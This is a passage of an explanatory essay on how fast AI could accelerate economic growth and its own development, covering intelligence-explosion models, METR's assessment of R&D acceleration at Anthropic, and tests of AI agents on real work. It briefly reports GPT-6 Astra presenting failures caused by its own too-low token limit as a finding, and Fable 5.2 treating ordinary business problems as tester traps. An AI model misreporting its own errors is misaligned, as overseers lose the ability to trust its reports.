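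These delays apply to each factory, but a robot economy could build many factories at once. The engineer's estimate also covers only a few years, less time than a new chip factory now takes. In Binder's calculation, robots and chips make up only a small part of the economy, so the economy could devote far more resources to them. Existing chips might also meet much of the early demand. At 130 workers per eight-chip server, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world after 2025 could in principle replace about 240 million workers, if they were used for nothing else.

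But a small industry can't necessarily grow quickly. Robots need chips, so a chip shortage would limit the number of working robots however cheap their bodies became. The disagreement is mostly about whether enormous investment could multiply the few specialised suppliers that chip factories depend on. Nobody has tried this at close to the necessary scale, so chips could delay the first few doublings even if they don't prevent later ones.

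### Who would buy it all?

Companies build factories because they expect to sell what they make. If output doubled every year, they might run out of customers long before they ran out of minerals. Many people would also have lost the wages they now spend.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. He also expects countries and companies to keep investing to avoid falling behind one another. After two years of doubling annually, a country would have four times the industrial output of a rival that began at the same level but had not started doubling, and it could use the extra capacity to make weapons.

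People clearly need more goods, but they can buy them only if they have an income. If a few owners keep most of what the machines produce, demand will depend on what those owners want, which might be more factories, weapons or very little. The production tables show the fastest the economy could grow, but not whether anyone will choose to grow it that fast.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute and academic co-authors, surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, a rate at which output takes 28 years to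 double.

Binder accuses economists of mostly avoiding the question of what would happen if AI could do all human work. The survey doesn't contradict his calculation, because its respondents predicted what will happen, while he worked out what would be possible after full automation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

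The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast the value of everything an economy sells, including haircuts and legal advice, while Binder counts physical output, such as steel and electricity. If machines made goods extremely cheap, physical output could grow much faster than its value.

The share of work that would still need people is probably more important. Binder points out that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, people could move to the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the last task too by then. But if machines could do only half of the tasks, the same reasoning implies that output could at most double before a shortage of people limited it again.

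## AI systems that help to build their successors

AI companies can get more out of the chips they already have by improving how they train and run models, and AI systems now do part of that work. In an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

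Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, a point the company says it has not reached. Others use the term whenever better models help to improve models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the term in a 2026 research note because of this confusion. The note examines how strong this feedback is and whether it is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up.

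### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware, and the resulting model improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips help to train AI that designs better robots.

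| Loop | Main delay | Estimated chance that the loop could keep accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to make enough of the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The software delay is shorter when post-training alone is enough. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

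The slowest loop has the best chance of accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design speeds up the next round. Doubling the number of software researchers may not double the number of discoveries, because researchers make the easy ones first. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI runs the first two loops together, and at about 90% if it runs all three. These estimates are their own judgements and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

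They expect companies to automate the software loop first, because the work takes place on computers and AI companies can collect data on it from their own staff. But specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge needed to make chips and teach it to their apprentices, and testing a new process requires making real wafers.

Each loop would also stop eventually. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the useful computing from a given set of chips by about 10¹³ before reaching physical limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in useful computing has produced roughly one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone might produce about four more.

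### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Software efficiency doubles when a developer can get the same capability from half as much computing. If AI systems do the research, each doubling lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less time than the last.

Whether progress speeds up when AI systems do the research depends on how much harder the discoveries become. Let r be the number of times software becomes twice as good when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and take ten months to do as much research as had ever been done before. If r is 1.2, software becomes 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as good. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but the systems now work 2.3 times as fast, so they finish in 8.7 months. The next doubling takes 7.6 months.

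If r is 0.8, software becomes only 1.74 times as good in the first ten months. The second round then takes 11.5 months and the third takes 13.2. AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly. The dividing line is at r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis doesn't specify how much each gain in intelligence helps with the next. The parameter r measures this. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each round of improvement would take about one and a half times as long as the one before if r were 0.4, and about a sixth as long if it were 3.6. Because the evidence doesn't settle whether software progress would speed up or slow down, they put the chance that it would speed up at about a half.

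The same quantity gives the rate of acceleration. If R is the total research done so far, software quality is A = Rʳ. Research proceeds in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to

A/R = A^(1 − 1/r)

For the growth rate to double, software itself must double N times, where

N = r/(r − 1)

An r of 1.25 gives five doublings, 1.5 gives three, and 3 gives one and a half. As r falls towards 1, the number of doublings, N, rises without limit.

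### The time needed to retrain

These calculations assume that every discovery immediately improves the AI researchers, but a developer often has to train a new model to benefit from a better method. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson examines whether retraining would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Davidson's best guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. AI progress involves both finding better methods and training a model with them, so its overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the time needed to find better methods. The developer uses a sixth to train an equally capable model with half the computing, which halves the training time on the same chips. Progress still accelerates, but doubling its pace takes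 six software doublings instead of five, or about 20% more.

Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

Davidson also built a toy spreadsheet model, which begins when a company has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and has a system that can do all AI research. At first, the efficiency of training methods doubles every month, which Davidson estimates is about ten times the 2025 pace. In one version, all the computing goes into research and every discovery takes effect immediately. The other version splits the computing equally between research and further training of the model.

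Better methods can't improve training that the model has already had. After 60 days, each operation is worth four of the original ones, but the model's total effective training is only 1.6 times what it was at the start. This is how long each version takes to reach infinite software quality, a sign that the explosion has run its course:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace (N) | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
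|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the toy model, with N = 3 and a 100-day first training run, retraining lengthens a five-month explosion to about 16 months. The theoretical argument pointed to only a modest delay because it assumed that companies shorten their training runs as progress gradually speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. In the toy model, research suddenly becomes ten times faster while runs still last over three months. With a 30-day first run, retraining only about doubles the explosion's length.

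Companies would have good reason to shorten their training runs in advance. The 1/g rule for the longest worthwhile run implies that a developer whose methods doubled in efficiency every month would gain nothing by training for more than about 44 days. The 100-day column therefore applies only if companies do not expect the breakthrough.

Both versions assume that a developer can spread a shorter training run over its chips without losing efficiency. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more. But Davidson leaves out improvements in post-training and in running models, which don't require a new pretraining run and could make an explosion faster. He concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless those improvements are large or training runs have already become much shorter.

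### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of computing. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Whitfill and Wu express this objection with the equation

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing available for research, and L is the research labour of people and machines. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ sets the scale. The function F combines computing and labour into a single amount of research effort.

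The result depends mainly on how easily labour can replace computing in F, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose both inputs have equal weight and labour increases a hundredfold while computing stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than double.

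When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that a software explosion is possible only if φ is greater than 1. Discoveries would then make later discoveries so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, and they consider this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible.

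Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. σ is 2 if companies use 2% more computing per researcher when researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour easily replaces computing. When they instead measured computing by the number of experiments it allowed at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. That is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

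The results differ because a given amount of computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and didn't know how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

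Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments, because they could choose their tests more carefully or learn to predict from small models what will happen in large ones. But some methods work well only in models trained with a lot of compute, so companies may have discovered them only because they kept getting more chips. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r. If r were 1.2, it would fall to 0.6, and software progress would slow with each round. He accepts that this could very plausibly prevent a software explosion.

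### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson's essay is mainly about data, a subject on which he is more confident. Training data has grown enormously along with computing, so critics argue that progress can't accelerate unless data grows faster too. He replies that better software gets the same capability from less computing and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, whereas each experiment needs its own computing time.

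Davidson takes the quality of data more seriously. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. According to reports he cites, OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once AI systems are better than the best human experts, nobody can give them better demonstrations, so they will have to produce their own. They might do this by thinking about a problem for much longer and then training on the result. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so he thinks this will work, but more slowly.

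AI systems that help to build their successors are also at a disadvantage with new techniques. Today's models know a great deal about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, it will have only its own notes to learn from. A human researcher might learn the new technique from a few papers, but a model with poor sample efficiency could need thousands of varied examples. An AI system that equals human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it has just invented. Davidson calls this handicap a "paradigm tax".

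A company could make up for a shortage of training material on a new technique by having AI systems write textbooks about it and practise using it in many settings. This takes computing power, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. The company could also look for ways for models to learn from fewer examples, and once it found them, the extra material would no longer be needed.

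Davidson mainly argues that these problems lengthen every stage but don't change whether each stage is shorter than the last. Suppose going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and going from there to superintelligence would take one month. If poorer data makes both stages 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion more than twice as long.

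This works only if the handicap is about the same at every stage. If each new technique has less in common with anything people have written about, the handicap could grow. A commenter on the essay argued that researchers also need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and that in a changing field they have to acquire it from very few examples. If AI systems can't do that, they may be unable to sustain an explosion until they learn about as efficiently as people. Davidson himself thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay when AI can do all AI research, because little of the available data shows how to make such judgements.

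### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

Researchers can now compare these models with some data from inside AI companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

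The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two years. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7 times.

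According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fall to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests that this figure is lower partly because much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which a company can do by adopting methods that others have already found.

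METR also warns that its starting point may have been an unusually slow period, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI likewise found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three focus on programming and mathematics, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.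 Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the assessment's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly through models assisting human researchers. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

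Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that this is too high because it overlooks the computing used for experiments. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, and the company doubles their computing to test the extra ideas, progress doubles. Without the extra computing, progress would rise only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI labour alone accounts for a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research computing in this way, and puts AI's share below 50%.

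The disagreement matters for Davidson's models, which hold the number of chips constant. Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year, so the company's results don't show how fast AI could improve software on a fixed set of chips.

Employees' own estimates of their productivity are much higher. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company to the same extent. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues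 disagree.

OpenAI's researchers also value their AI tools highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. Yet Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the pace at which its models were improving. A tool can therefore be very valuable to researchers without doubling the speed of progress.

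Even if AI caused the whole speed-up at Anthropic, the speed-up could be a one-time gain. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to jump when AI takes over research from people, whatever the value of r, and then to speed up further or slow down again. One doubling of the pace fits either outcome. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much labour and computing each later software improvement required, and Anthropic removed most such evidence from the report.

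METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR found no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, whether from computing, data or a lack of new ideas, though its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

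### Longer tasks

METR also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR (2025), which introduced this measure, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. If that rate held, horizons would grow about tenfold a year.

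Growth with a steady doubling time is fast, but Davidson uses "acceleration" only for growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A doubling of the time horizon also isn't the same as a doubling of software, and it can't be used to calculate r, because longer horizons could come from more training compute as well as better methods.

Real research tasks have proved harder for AI systems than the tests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% time horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's longest horizon. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task times. Naam notes that an expert who already knows a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR used. He finds larger gaps at an 80% success rate, with horizons of only about 16 minutes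 at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The agents' success also varied with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. By Amdahl's law, any steps left to people would limit the speed of the whole project.

Research should be easiest to automate when the experiments are small and a computer can score the results. But success at such research wouldn't show that AI agents could improve a frontier model, which may require tests that occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

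AI systems do worse when they have to decide what is worth measuring. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson's models begin only when AI can do this part of the research too.

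## From a finished model to a useful worker

Hanson doubted that copied workers would start at full skill, because people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. The same doubt applies to AI models. A new copy starts with everything in its weights, so within seconds it can write a program in any common language or explain a tax rule. But it lacks facts that were not in its training data, such as why a firm changed suppliers last year or which of two conflicting spreadsheets its managers trust.

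Employees usually remember what they learn on the job, but a copy of a model loses it when the session ends, unless the operator has arranged to save it. The copy's weights normally stay fixed during use, so whatever it works out during a task exists only in its context.

Models seem to learn poorly from practice even when they can try again, judging by results on a complex board game test that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July. They do better when a new task resembles something they know. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, although it knew less about the sequel than about the original. The best human players win about 95%.

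### Teaching a copy about a workplace

The quickest way to teach a copy about a firm is to put the firm's documents in its context. According to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, the two leading models of September 2026 each accepted about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. A person would need 52 hours to read that much. Both developers charged $10 for a model to read a million tokens. Reading the same text again cost $1 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.25 with Fable 5.1, because the chips can reuse earlier calculations. For an agent that made 200 requests a day with a full context, rereading alone would cost $200 a day with GPT-6 Astra or $50 with Fable 5.1.

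Developers rely on this method themselves. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, links to what appear to be Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 and says they are 950,000 characters long. That is roughly 160,000 words, or about a fifth of a million-token context.

A copy writing 60 tokens a second continuously would fill even a large context of a million tokens in less than five hours. The software then usually replaces the older material with a summary, which loses detail.

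An agent can keep what it learns for longer by saving it in a file, which later copies can read when they start. Buteau summarises a post by Corey Epstein, who recommends this because models otherwise forget a company's coding conventions and past decisions every time someone opens a new session. Notes work well for facts, such as which customers want invoices in euros, but less well for judgement, since an experienced manager may not be able to write down how they know a deal is about to fail. The copy also has to find the right note when it needs it.

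Models that are excellent at shorter tasks still struggle to manage a business over many months. The company Andon Labs tests them on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that runs for a year. Zvi relays the company's finding that Fable 5.2 performed disappointingly, had trouble with memory and paid 40% more for its stock. The model also treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps set by the testers, and placed small orders to avoid risk.

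A firm can instead have the model trained further on its own past work, which changes the weights. To reduce computation, engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so that many customers can share one loaded model. But models need many examples to learn from, and a firm may have only a handful for its rarest and most expensive problems. New training can also damage old skills, so engineers have to mix in earlier material and test the model again.

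Researchers call it "continual learning" when a system keeps learning from experience without losing what it already knows. People do this all the time. Developers can approximate it by retraining a model often, but someone has to collect the experience, decide which parts of it were successful, and check the result.

### A recruit's first months

People also need time to become useful in a new job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies occupations by the training people typically need after they are hired. Customer service representatives need up to a month, wholesale sales representatives between one month and a year, and machinists more than a year.

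A copy can skip some of this training, because it already has general knowledge that a recruit may be acquiring. It still needs to learn about the particular workplace, and there the recruit has an advantage. A recruit overhears conversations, asks whoever is nearby and notices when a colleague looks unhappy with the recruit's work. A copy gets this information only if someone records it or gives the copy access to the people and systems involved.

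Copying an AI system saves time mainly after the first copy has been prepared for the job. Suppose a firm spends three months writing down its procedures and correcting the first copy's mistakes, about as long as it spends on a new sales representative. The next hundred copies can read the notes in seconds, while the next hundred recruits need three months each. The firm also keeps the notes, whereas an experienced employee's knowledge can be lost when that person leaves. But if the firm has work for only one copy, copying hardly helps, because the first copy still takes three months to prepare.

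### Sharing weights instead of talking

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued since 2023 that digital copies can pool what they learn far better than people can. If 10,000 copies of a model each train on different material, each copy can compute how its own weights should change. Averaging these changes and applying the result to every copy lets each one benefit from what the others learned.

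People can't do this because every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the pupil's brain has to adjust until the pupil can produce similar answers. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits, so a person speaking ten sentences a minute conveys around 17 bits a second. Sending the weights of a trillion-weight model across a data centre in 20 seconds moves about 400 billion bits a second, more than 20 billion times as much.

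That ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in learning. Most of the file repeats what the receiving copy already had. If the new lesson is that a customer has moved, one sentence conveys it just as well. Sharing weights is most useful for skills that are hard to describe, such as recognising a tumour in a scan.

Averaging also requires that the copies have the same structure and nearly the same starting weights, and that they combine their changes before they drift too far apart. The copies also need some measure of success to learn from. A copy that gives a company bad strategic advice may get no useful signal for years.

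Training works by averaging in this way, so current systems fully achieve Hinton's kind of pooling while they are being trained. After release, mainly small, specialised models do. Google has used it since 2017 to improve its phone keyboard. Each phone calculates changes to the model from what its owner types, and a server averages those changes, so the typing can stay on the phone. The coding tool Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. By September 2025, Cursor's maker was retraining that model on which suggestions programmers accepted, and each round took an hour and a half to two hours.

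Improvements to large general models spread much more slowly. A developer can collect conversations and ratings from millions of users, but usually puts the lessons into a new version weeks or months later. Until then, copies can share only text. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents pooled their ideas through messages and summaries, much as a group of mathematicians would, but they could read and write faster.

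Firms may also refuse to share. A law firm wouldn't want its clients' files used to train a model that its rivals can hire.

### Testing models on freelance work

Naam argues that most tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using human judges. It includes 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, although some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

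An agent gets the client's brief and the files needed for the job. Evaluators then compare its work with what the human professional delivered, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In mid-2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from a previous high of 4.17%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from six projects to about 99 in a little over a year.

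Some of the increase came from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models before the mid-2026 tests. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Remote Labor Index*, also labels the index "Not enough info", meaning Epoch AI has neither verified the test nor found it flawed. But Zvi considers the latest gain large and important, and a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is hard to explain by those improvements alone.

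A success rate well below 100% can still save a client a lot of time. Suppose checking an agent's work takes one hour, and doing the project without AI takes 11.5. If the client tries the agent first and does the work by hand whenever it fails, the average time is

1 + (1 − success rate) × 11.5 hours

At 2.5%, the client spends an average of 12.2 hours, so trying the agent wastes time. At 41.3%, the average falls to about 7.8 hours, a saving of a third. The break-even rate is about 9%, which the best agents passed between early and mid-2026. This assumes the client can reliably spot bad work, which may be hard for a client who hired a freelancer for their expertise.

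The index mostly tests skills already in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each project's brief and files contained everything the agent needed, and they excluded work that requires talking to people or waiting to see the results. An employee needs to know much more about the company than a freelancer who does a two-day project for a stranger.

### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

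In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks that staff there had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it alone. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho says he deliberately picked tasks that required long-term planning, creativity and taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI expanded the test in October. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, planning research and investigating data centres. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

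*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for human staff. Their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected outright. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one.

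A model that meets 65% of the requirements may fully complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Other tests show a similar gap. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict marking, according to Zvi's article.

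In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two new models and four others on real Epoch AI tasks in November. None met the employee standard either, even though Fable and Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

The test is demanding in ways that affect the comparison with people. A new employee would usually get comments on a first draft, and many would need them. Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If more tasks are removed because models can do them, the test will understate how much of the work AI has taken over. But Epoch AI's staff know more about using AI than most employers do, so an ordinary firm might get worse results from the same models.

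Fable 5.2's results on the two tests are compatible because it can do many self-contained projects as well as a professional but can't yet replace a researcher who has to judge what an experiment means and what colleagues will find useful. A new copy is therefore ready for some work as soon as it is made, and the amount of such work has grown very quickly.

### The case for slow adoption

A capable model changes little until people use it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption could take decades in important areas, no matter how quickly models improve. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay.

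Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

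They also argue that some learning can't be rushed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies limit such experiments for good reason.

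### The case for fast adoption

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that they don't need an institution's permission. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train staff before it installs a sepsis detector, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

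These figures show that individuals can adopt AI very quickly, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about high-stakes decisions. A hospital needs much stronger evidence that a model is safe before letting it prescribe drugs than a doctor needs before asking it for a second opinion, because the doctor still makes the decision and takes responsibility for it.

On self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them in ten or twenty hours. It therefore sees the slow progress of self-driving cars as a problem of data efficiency that better AI could solve. But learning to drive safely and proving that one drives safely are different problems. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in 250 million miles would be

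e^(−1.2 × 2.5) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A company would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than people. A thousand cars driving 250 miles a day would take 1,000 days, and 10,000 cars would take 100. Copying the software to more cars speeds this up, but only if regulators allow 10,000 cars on the road before anyone has proved that they are safe. Simulations and less serious accidents can provide earlier evidence, though regulators then have to decide how much to trust it.

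The AI Futures Project expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, so its main argument doesn't depend on ordinary firms. AI companies face few of the usual obstacles, and OpenAI's experience supports this. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the work OpenAI's agents did each day rose from half an eight-hour day per researcher to 5.7 such days. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. But the agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, and staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people.

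### How much people use AI at work

Estimates of uptake depend heavily on what a survey measures. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, though a computer cost far more to try than a chatbot does. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

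At least one measure of AI adoption fell soon after the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. In November 2025, The Economist estimated from a US Census Bureau survey that 11% of Americans were using AI at work, down one percentage point, with a sharp fall at the largest companies (*Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*). The survey asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, so it could easily miss employees who use a chatbot without telling their managers.

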